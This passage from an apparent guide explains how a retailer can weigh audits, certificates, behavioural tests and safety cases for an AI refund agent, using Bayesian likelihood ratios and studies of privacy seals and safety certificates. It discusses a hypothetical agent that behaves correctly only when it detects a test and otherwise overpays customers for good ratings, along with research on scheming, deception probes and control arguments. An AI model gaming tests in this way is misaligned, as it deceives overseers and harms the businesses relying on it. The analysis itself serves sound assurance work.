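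The guidance suggests that an inspector who suspects this should compare several of a firm's reports, often about five. A buyer usually has only one, but can still check it for warning signs:

- **The description could fit any company.** A report on the refund agent's vendor should mention its actual products, suppliers and systems. "Cloud architecture including databases and servers" describes almost every software business.
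- **The tests lack detail.** The auditor should explain what they inspected and how many items they sampled. "Reviewed the policy" shows that a policy exists, but not that anyone follows it.
- **A conclusion doesn't match its control.** In the leaked reports, the control for cybersecurity insurance had a conclusion about security incidents.
- **The auditor couldn't test a control because nothing had happened.** This is often legitimate, but the buyer can compare it with public information. If the vendor announced a new head of security in May, a report covering May shouldn't state that no key staff changed.
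- **The audit was implausibly quick.** An auditor can't observe three months of operation in two weeks.
- **The same odd sentences appear elsewhere.** A retailer that has SOC 2 reports from several suppliers can search them for matching mistakes, especially if the same firm signed them.
- **The auditor is hard to trace.** The buyer should look up the firm's licence and latest peer review, and contact the firm directly to confirm that it issued the report.

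By this standard, the two unapproved changes in the refund agent vendor's SOC 2 report are mildly reassuring about the auditor, because somebody evidently examined 25 real changes and recorded what was wrong. A report without exceptions is weaker evidence that the auditor was looking, though it may describe an excellent company.

### Assurance levels for AI developers

The refund agent's vendor bought its language model from another company, so the retailer also depends on whoever audits that company. Such audits are at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for companies whose models are at most about a year behind the most capable ones. Auditors would use confidential information to verify the companies' claims about safety and security and to compare their practices with relevant standards.

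The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, including models that it uses only internally.

Level 1 corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

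A stated level would help a buyer, who can't tell from the word "audited" how much the auditor took on trust. If a label had shown that the reviewers relied on Microsoft's account for most of the services, many of the problems with GCC High would have been obvious. But a high level wouldn't mean that a system was safe, because an auditor with excellent access could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards were poor.

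Brundage and colleagues also try to address the incentives that caused trouble in Gujarat. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming that a company had passed tests the company had selected, and another body would audit the auditors.

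They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, since a new model or a change to the surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days. The retailer would benefit from a similar rule, under which a finding about the refund agent expires when the vendor replaces the model, even if the certificate's expiry date has not passed.

Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the proposal. That is not a reason to reject it, but someone without that interest should help decide how much auditing is worth paying for.

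### What behavioural tests can't verify

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that testers can't learn everything they need by watching what a model does. If they are right, giving testers more access matters more. Their position paper concerns claims that something dangerous is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive.

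Suppose one version of the refund agent always pays the correct amount, while another does so only when it detects a test and otherwise overpays customers who are likely to give it a good rating. If the second version detects every test, both will have the same perfect test record. Another 3,000 test emails, or even 3 million, wouldn't distinguish them.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to verify a law's claims and the access independent testers can get. They rank access on a scale that runs from seeing only the model's behaviour, to reading internal documents, to examining some of the model's workings, to examining all of them. None of the seven laws and guidelines they examine closely matches all its claims to the available access. California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, does especially badly because it covers catastrophic capabilities,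 while outsiders usually can't see inside the models.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement, and they have checked only four of the 21 instruments in their full inventory against the original legal text. The logical point doesn't depend on the ratings, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests because it applies fully only to a model that recognises every test. If the deceptive refund agent failed to recognise one test email in 100, it would behave as it does in real use on about 30 of 3,000, and testers would have a good chance of noticing. Tests that closely resemble real work can therefore still provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, though that evidence weakens as models get better at telling tests from real use.

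Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for many other claims, including those about bias, robustness and whether a model has a particular ability. A claim about the rate of wrong refunds is similar, so the retailer can learn most of what it needs from ordinary tests. It would need more than these tests if the vendor claimed that the agent "has no hidden goals".

The proposed remedy is to examine the model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses this activity to predict something, such as whether an answer is deceptive. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that rate, 50,000 honest replies a day would produce 500 false alarms. The researchers had access to the model's weights, which outside auditors usually lack.

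Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer backs a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, tests that disable parts of the model to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. A verifier would try to reproduce the results in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. These rules would make clear what would lead the auditor to reject the claim.

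A serious objection is that this could replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe may pick up a pattern that accompanies honesty in the test without causing it, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu reply that agreement between three methods is harder to fake than a good score on one, and that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers for more modest claims. This seems right, because a legal requirement to prove a property doesn't make it verifiable.

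### Access on the developer's terms

Outside evaluators usually need a developer's agreement to see confidential information. Brundage and colleagues say that developers typically grant this access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The agreed scope can leave out the most worrying subject, and a delay can matter if the model goes on sale first.

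Seth and Sankarapu used voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what access independent testers can get. These agreements mostly let evaluators test a model's behaviour before release. Such tests are useful for measuring error rates but can't settle whether the model has a hidden objective.

If the refund agent's vendor cites an outside evaluation of its language model, the retailer should ask whether the evaluator could choose what to test and whether it could have published a bad result without the developer's permission.

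## Calculating how much a certificate should change a safety estimate

An auditor who is independent, well informed and willing to refuse a certificate is less likely to certify an unsafe product. But a buyer also needs to know how often safe products get certificates. The rates for safe and unsafe products determine how much a certificate should raise the buyer's confidence that a product is safe.

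### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Suppose 100 vendors each offer a refund agent, and half of the agents are safe, meaning that they pay fewer than one wrong refund per 1,000 emails. If 40 of the 50 safe agents and 20 of the 50 unsafe ones have a certificate, then 40 of the 60 certified agents are safe. Learning that an agent is certified therefore raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to 67%. If 40 of the unsafe agents had the certificate instead of 20, only 40 of the 80 certified agents would be safe, and learning that an agent is certified would leave the probability at 50%, even though 80% of safe agents have the certificate.

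Bayes' rule gives the general formula. P(safe | certificate) means the probability that a system is safe, given that it has a certificate:

P(safe | certificate) = P(safe) × P(certificate | safe) ÷ P(certificate)

A certificate therefore raises the probability of safety only if P(certificate | safe) is greater than P(certificate), the certification rate among all systems. That overall rate is an average of the rates among safe and unsafe systems, weighted by how common each kind is, so the rate among safe systems can exceed the average only if it also exceeds the rate among unsafe systems. Edelman (2009) derives this test in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* and uses it to judge privacy seals on websites.

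The likelihood ratio is the certification rate among safe systems divided by the rate among unsafe ones. In the first example it is 80% divided by 40%, or 2. It is easiest to use with odds, which here are the probability that the system is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe. Multiplying the odds before seeing the certificate by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after. With a ratio of 2, odds of 1 to 1 (a 50% probability that the system is safe) become 2 to 1 (about 67%). A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means the certificate should make a buyer more worried.

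Each ratio applies to a particular property, so the same certificate might have a ratio of 3 for "the vendor keeps backups" and 1 for "the agent pays the right refunds".

### Privacy seals on half a million websites

Edelman studied two privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. One came from TRUSTe, the company that skipped many of its promised yearly checks, and the other from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network. His sample was about half a million of the sites most visited by customers of a large US internet provider.

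To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave a new email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman discloses that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Seal | Trustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Trustworthy sites without it | Untrustworthy sites without it | Likelihood ratio |
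|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 515,309 | 13,148 | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 284 | 3 | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.4 |

TRUSTe had certified 874 of the 516,183 trustworthy sites, or 0.17%, and 50 of the 13,198 untrustworthy ones, or 0.38%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 0.45. A TRUSTe seal was therefore evidence against a site. How far it should have lowered a visitor's confidence depends on how confident the visitor was to begin with:

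| Probability that a site is trustworthy, before seeing a seal | After seeing a TRUSTe seal | After seeing a BBBOnLine seal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 31% | 71% |
| 90% | 80% | 96% |
| 97.5%, the rate in Edelman's sample | 94.6% | 99.0% |

The last row may help explain how a seal with a ratio below 1 could stay in use. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. But a visitor who trusted every site with the seal would have been right about 19 times in 20, and so would have had little reason to doubt it.

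More than 99% of both kinds of site had no TRUSTe seal, so the likelihood ratio for not having one was about 1.002, which is almost no evidence either way. When few suppliers hold a certificate, a buyer who rejects every supplier without one will reject mostly good suppliers.

The BBBOnLine figure is based on only three untrustworthy sites. If the seal made no difference, we would expect about seven among its 287 sites, and would see three or fewer about 7% of the time. Three more untrustworthy sites would have cut the ratio from 2.4 to about 1.2. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 7.5, so the data are compatible with a useless seal or a very good one. TRUSTe's interval, from about 0.34 to 0.59, is well below 1.

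### Why TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign

Neither seal restricted the behaviour that SiteAdvisor measured. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week, or offer them spyware, and still meet the rules for both seals. Edelman considers the comparison fair because visitors treated the seals as a general sign of good business practice. The comparison is therefore a good test of what visitors inferred from a seal, though it is poor evidence of whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules.

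If the seal's rules had only been irrelevant, the ratio would have been about 1. A ratio of 0.45 means the seal must also have attracted worse sites than average. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which sites with the most to hide gain the most from a seal because visitors would otherwise distrust them. TRUSTe's seal was also easy to get, because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year, earned nothing from refusals, and revoked only two certifications in its first ten years.

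BBBOnLine was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen privacy rules. The checks took time, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates before closing the programme to new applicants.

A rival explanation is that TRUSTe's customers ran more complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, TRUSTe's seal was still a significantly bad sign. He writes that BBBOnLine's good result also holds for these sites, but his regression estimate for them is negative and not statistically significant. The evidence against TRUSTe's seal is therefore much stronger than the evidence for BBBOnLine's.

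TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. Of the sites it had certified by January 1999, 2.2% were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those on its list in January 2006. Edelman had no record of the sites' earlier behaviour, so he judged them all by their recent behaviour. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less trustworthy sites then paid for the seal to benefit from it.

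TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It accepted that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", but said SiteAdvisor sometimes made the opposite mistake and was no authority on privacy. Of four bad sites that Edelman had named, two had left the programme and a third, FunWebProducts, had never been in it, though TRUSTe had mistakenly listed it.

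Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its certification for more than 13 months. He also found six near-identical sister sites of FunWebProducts on TRUSTe's list. His data came from that list, so the mistake could have distorted his result. But even if all seven sites were among the 50 untrustworthy ones and none had held a seal, the ratio would rise only to 0.52.

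The 12% failure rate is a weak defence by itself because it doesn't show whether TRUSTe's checks separated good applicants from bad ones. If TRUSTe had rejected 12% of both good and bad applicants, its checks would not have changed the likelihood ratio. A buyer who hears that a certification body rejects many applicants should ask what the rejected ones had in common.

### Workplace safety certificates

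A certificate can be a good sign for two reasons. Safer organisations may be more likely to apply (a selection effect), and earning the certificate may make an organisation safer. Suppose an average factory has 10 injuries a year, and the factories that seek certification have only 9 beforehand. If certification then cuts their injuries by 20%, to 7.2, certified factories will have 28% fewer injuries than average, but certification will have caused only 1.8 of the 2.8 fewer injuries.

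Researchers have tried to separate the two for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers a management system. A speaker in *The Future in Focus*, a webinar from LRQA, which certifies such systems, says the standard doesn't require any particular level of safety performance.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, so the study estimated the effect of certification by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how the number of cases changed in each group. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted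 work by 24%. The research focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which sells certification. Matching can't rule out differences that the data don't record, such as a new manager who brings in both the standard and better habits, so BSI overstates the result when it says the research "was able to conclusively prove" the benefit.

A Danish study found that workplaces that sought safety certification were already safer than others, but found no evidence that certification made them safer still. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, followed 13,102 workplaces from 2010 to 2018, of which 805 adopted a certified safety system. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was 14% below that of the others two years before certification and 15% below three years after. The study also found no reduction in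 reportable accidents overall.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Dyreborg and colleagues note that some Danish workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification. If so, the standard helped before the certificate was issued. Researchers who start measuring early enough will count that improvement as an effect, while those who start later will count it as selection.

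A certificate's value as evidence of safety depends on which firms are being compared. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 5,147 Spanish firms and found somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee in certified firms, but neither difference was statistically significant. Fatal accidents were about 13 times as common in certified firms, at 0.586 per 1,000 employees against 0.046 in uncertified firms. Certification almost certainly didn't cause the extra deaths. It was more common in dangerous industries, and these averages don't adjust for industry. So a certificate may be a good sign when a buyer compares two builders, but a bad sign when comparing a builder with a bank.

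A retailer choosing between two finished products hardly needs to know whether better vendors seek certification or certification improves vendors, because the likelihood ratio includes both effects. The distinction matters a great deal to a retailer that tells its existing vendor to get certified. That vendor won't have chosen to apply, so the retailer can count only on the improvement that certification causes. If a government or a large customer makes a certificate compulsory for everyone, the selection effect disappears, and the certificate becomes a weaker signal than it was when the researchers studied it.

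The size of the effect matters too. Nobody has shown that an AI certificate works as well as OHSAS 18001 apparently did in the United States. If one did and cut errors by 20%, an agent that would otherwise make 50 wrong refunds a day would make 40.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The most impressive figure for any of these schemes comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government certificate for basic computer security. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. An organisation seeking the ordinary certificate assesses itself, and a certification body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an assessor to test a sample of the organisation's systems.

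In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech she gave as the UK's cyber security minister in October 2024, Clark said the government could now prove that the scheme improved security. Her main evidence was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. Taken at face value, and if claims are rare, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12, far higher than either privacy seal's.

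The comparison has several weaknesses. Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the data came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. According to Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), this insurance covers up to £25,000 and is open only to organisations with a turnover below £20 million. The figure may therefore not apply to large companies. Some certificate holders also told the evaluators that they already had more generous insurance. If attackers hit one of them, it might well claim on the larger policy instead, and the attack would be missing from the free insurer's data.

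The comparison group may also be unusual. An earlier version of the figure, 80%, compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. The certified organisations got the insurance free, while the others presumably chose to buy it, perhaps because they expected to need it. If so, the comparison would make certification look more effective than it is.

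Selection is also likely. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 of more than five million eligible UK organisations, fewer than 1%, held the certificate in February 2024. Users told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have put the controls in place anyway, and the evaluators suggest that such organisations may already have been more inclined towards good security. However, 35% said they first sought certification mainly because government contracts required it.

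The evaluators asked people for their opinions rather than counting attacks, because attacks can be infrequent and organisations may be reluctant to report them. Clark cited their finding that 82% of certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them from common threats. But the evaluators found similarly high confidence about cyber security among organisations that had never held a certificate, and suspected overconfidence. When they asked users who manage supplier risk through the scheme whether incidents had fallen, 8% said yes, 35% said no, and 57% found it too hard to tell.

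The best evidence that Cyber Essentials works comes from a more direct test, a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues cited by Pye Tait Consulting. The controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet, and none were mitigated without them. This is evidence about the controls themselves, so an uncertified organisation that uses them should get the same protection. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, which promotes the certificate, attributes the 92% to organisations with the "controls in place", but the insurer's data compare organisations with and without certificates.

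### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a close precedent for responsible-AI principles. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, created it in 1989, after disasters such as Bhopal had sharply lowered public opinion of the industry. Members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

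*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the industry's self-regulation program. Membership was therefore a bad sign about a company's emissions, as the TRUSTe seal was about a website.

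Members didn't improve faster than other companies after they joined. They improved more slowly in the main analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter one that compared each company with itself over time. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it didn't speed it up. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

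The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. An association could have truthfully advertised both its principles and a large improvement, but only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the two were probably unconnected. Similarly, if an AI company reports fewer incidents since it adopted its principles, its competitors may have improved just as much.

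King and Lenox's findings describe Responsible Care before its later reforms. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme said it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna report in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) that outside certification became mandatory from 2005.

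### What makes a certificate informative

The schemes with the weakest results had requirements that didn't directly address the outcome people cared about. TRUSTe had no rule about spyware, and Responsible Care set no limit on emissions. Cyber Essentials, by contrast, requires specific defences against the attacks it is meant to stop. OHSAS 18001 is a partial exception, because certified US workplaces were safer even though it sets no limit on injuries. But it concerns one kind of harm, which employers can count, and a manager who follows its procedures will look at injuries. ISO/IEC 42001 covers every kind of AI risk and lets the organisation decide which ones matter.

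Verification has to be good enough to overcome adverse selection. Suppose vendors of unsafe agents are three times as likely to apply for a certificate as vendors of safe ones, because they have more to gain. An auditor passes every safe agent and fails half of the unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1.5, or about 0.67, so a certificate is still evidence against safety, even though the audit is useful. The auditor would have to fail more than two-thirds of the unsafe agents before a certificate became evidence of safety. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

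A certificate can also separate good vendors from bad ones if it costs the bad ones more. A high fee doesn't do this when everyone pays the same. TRUSTe charged an honest site the same fee as one that sold its users' addresses, and the second might have earned it back sooner. A guarantee works better, such as a promise by the refund agent's vendor to repay the retailer for every wrong refund. At 50,000 emails a day and €200 a mistake, that promise costs €10,000 a day if the agent gets one email in 1,000 wrong, but €100 a day if it gets one in 100,000 wrong. A vendor that knows its agent is bad can't afford to make that offer for long.

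Certifiers have been reluctant to guarantee their certifications. According to Edelman, TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. A buyer can ask a certification body what it would owe if a certificate turned out to be wrong. The answer shows how much the body is willing to stake on its own judgement.

### Several certificates based on the same evidence

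The likelihood ratios of several certificates can be multiplied only if the certificates are independent. This means that among unsafe agents, those that get one certificate are no more likely than the rest to get another, and the same is true among safe agents. If a vendor has four independent certificates, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 16, which would raise the retailer's estimate that the agent is safe from 50% to 94%.

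In the earlier example of 50 safe and 50 unsafe agents, 40 of the safe ones and 20 of the unsafe ones hold certificate A. The same numbers of safe and unsafe agents hold certificate B. The table shows how much certificate B adds to certificate A in three cases.

| How the auditors work | Safe agents with both | Unsafe agents with both | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that an agent with both is safe |
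|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's auditor collects independent evidence | 32 | 8 | 4 | 80% |
| B's auditor reuses most of A's evidence | 39 | 18 | 2.2 | 68% |
| B's auditor reuses all of A's evidence | 40 | 20 | 2 | 67% |

In the bottom row, every agent that passes A also passes B, so certificate B adds no evidence. If A's auditor accepts a false record, B's auditor accepts it too. The combined ratio is A's ratio multiplied by B's ratio among agents that already have A, which is 1 here.

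Certificates often overlap. Cyber Essentials Plus adds evidence to Cyber Essentials because an assessor tests the organisation's systems, but both cover the same five controls. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held 41,199 of these certificates because some had both. Standards for management systems overlap too. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* describes the management clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 as similar to those of another ISO standard that some companies already meet. A vendor can save work by using one training record or risk register for both audits, but this gives the buyer little new information.

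Certificates can also share errors if they rely on the same supplier. LiteLLM, the software company caught up in the dispute over Delve, advertised both SOC 2 and ISO 27001. If Delve's ready-made evidence was false, as its anonymous accuser alleges, it could have undermined both.

The refund agent's vendor has a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The accountant and the certification auditors examined different things, so the two documents provide some independent evidence about how well the vendor is run. But both audits ended before the vendor launched the agent. If neither document is relevant to whether refunds are correct, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that question, and so does the pair.

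The retailer can judge how much the certificates overlap by asking the vendor which records each auditor examined, whether one auditor relied on another's work, and whether the same consultant prepared the evidence for both audits. A certificate deserves extra weight if its auditor examined something no one else had checked.

### The missing data on AI certificates

No published study appears to compare AI errors or incidents at organisations with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or any other AI certificate. The likelihood ratio of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore unknown. Such studies are missing partly because the standard is only three years old. Researchers would also need a reliable list of certificate holders and an outcome measured consistently across organisations. The US study of workplace safety used certification bodies' records for the first and government injury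 data for the second.

Public information on ISO/IEC 42001 is poor. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that the world's first accreditation for the standard does not appear in the relevant national register. Buyers may therefore have trouble confirming that a certification body is qualified.

The retailer has to use its judgement to choose a ratio, and evidence from other fields suggests it could be above or below 1. If the retailer thinks the ratio lies between 0.5 and 2, a certificate could move its confidence from 50% to anywhere between 33% and 67%. A ratio slightly above 1 seems a reasonable guess for a certificate whose scope includes the product and whose auditor recorded real faults. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the retailer's confidence from 50% to 55%.

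A test of the agent can change the estimate much more. Suppose a good agent makes one wrong refund in 10,000 emails and a bad one makes one in 1,000. The good agent has a 74% chance of handling 3,000 emails without a mistake, and the bad one, as before, about 5%. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 15 and raises the retailer's estimate that the agent is good from 50% to 94%. With only 300 emails, the ratio would be 1.3, barely higher than the one guessed for the certificate.

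## Building a safety argument in which conformity is one piece of evidence

A clean run of 3,000 test emails and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are evidence about different things, so the retailer can't simply combine them into one figure for safety. It has to work out which claim each supports and which claims have no support. Engineers in several industries do this with a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting.

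AI developers are only starting to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "the refund agent is acceptably safe for this retailer". Its writers break this into sub-claims that are small enough to check. An argument explains why the top claim follows from the sub-claims, and evidence supports each of the smallest sub-claims. A defeater is a reason why a step might fail. For example, if the retailer also gets mail in French, testing the agent only on English emails is a defeater.

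*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example of a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The example adds warrants, which state what each step of the argument depends on. Its conclusion is that RobotCorp could show the agent was safe once it had built certain controls and collected the evidence. It doesn't conclude that the agent is safe to deploy, because the decision-maker in the scenario only has to decide whether to fund more work. A vendor's safety case may also be a plan for showing safety later, so a buyer should check whether the evidence exists yet.

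### Three ways to argue that an AI system is safe

Clymer and colleagues wrote about catastrophes, but their main forms of argument also work for refunds.

An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. For example, a spam filter can't write emails, so it can't email one customer the details of another's order. For a more capable system, testers list the ways it might cause harm, design tasks it would have to master first, and show that it fails those tasks even after being trained on them.

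A control argument is that the system could cause the harm, but restrictions prevent it from doing so. Testers assume that the model or its users will try the best strategy for getting around them, and check whether the restrictions still work.

A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but reliably won't. Testers observe its behaviour in many circumstances, and the developer then has to explain why it will behave the same way in use. (Clymer and colleagues add a fourth form for much more powerful systems, in which people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.)

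The refund agent writes fluent emails and can read order histories, so the vendor can't argue that the agent is unable to disclose an order. The vendor has to argue from control or trustworthiness.

Google DeepMind has published an inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

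*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case. The paper challenges the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents that involved no stealth. Overseers might be better or worse at catching deliberate sabotage, but these cases show that a single bad change can do enormous damage if it gets through ordinary checks.

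The reviewers also found that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the model's performance on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Bloomfield also helped develop the review method, so the paper isn't an independent test of it. However, the Knight Capital example doesn't depend on whether the method is sound.

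### A short case for the refund agent

Barrett and colleagues expect a top claim to specify the system, its setting, the harm and how long the claim stays valid. The retailer might write: "From January to June 2027, version 1.3 of the agent will do no more harm than we have accepted when answering our customers' email." The retailer has accepted up to 50 wrong refunds a day and no disclosures of one customer's data to another.

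Suppose the retailer has now run its own trial. Its staff picked 3,000 of last year's emails at random and had the agent answer them on a copy of the retailer's systems. The agent made no wrong refunds and disclosed nobody's data.

| Sub-claim | Form of argument | Evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a wrong refund on fewer than one email in 1,000 | Trustworthiness | The retailer's trial | Customers may start writing about different problems |
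| Refunds can't exceed €60,000 a day | Control | A test of the cap in the retailer's payment system | Somebody could raise the cap |
| The agent does not disclose one customer's data to another | Control | Tests showing that the account lookup returns only the sender's own records | An outsider could forge a customer's address |
| The vendor's access limits stay in place | Control | The SOC 2 report, which supports "access limits operated during this period" | The period ended before the agent's launch |
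| Somebody notices serious faults and stops the agent | Control | The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which supports "someone is responsible for reviewing incidents" | The person responsible may be slow |

Neither the SOC 2 report nor the certificate supports the claim about disclosure, because neither auditor examined what the agent tells customers. That claim depends on the account lookup. If the lookup returns only records for the sender's address, the agent can't confuse two customers who have the same name. The retailer still has to deal with other ways the claim could be false. It can reject emails that fail a check for forged addresses, and it can start a new session for each email so that nothing carries over from the previous customer. But neither step would stop an engineer at the vendor from removing the lookup's restriction by mistake.

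A test in December shows that the restriction worked then. The SOC 2 report is a reason to expect that it will still work in March, because it is evidence that the vendor controls access and changes to its software. However, the accountant found that two of 25 sampled changes had no approval, which weakens this evidence. The retailer could therefore repeat the test of the lookup every night, which would take little effort and make the case depend less on the report.

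The certificate is weak evidence for the last sub-claim. In the earlier example of duplicate refunds, a named manager reviewed the log as required, and the fault still lasted 28 days. A drill would be better evidence. The retailer could plant a fault in a copy of the system and time how long somebody takes to stop the agent.

Conformity has a recognised place in safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "normative and conformance" arguments as one type, alongside others such as comparative and risk-based arguments. The table leaves out the vendor's responsible-AI principles because publishing a principle such as reliability doesn't make any sub-claim more likely to be true.

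### What 3,000 clean trials show

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one email. If the trials are independent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

If the true failure rate were higher than about 0.1%, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% means. At 50,000 emails a day, a 0.1% rate would still mean 50 failures a day.

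A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials:

| Clean trials | Failures that the result still allows | How long the retailer takes to receive that many emails |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 a day | 9 minutes |
| 3,000 | 50 a day | An hour and a half |
| 150,000 | 1 a day | 3 days |
| 55 million | 1 a year | 3 years |

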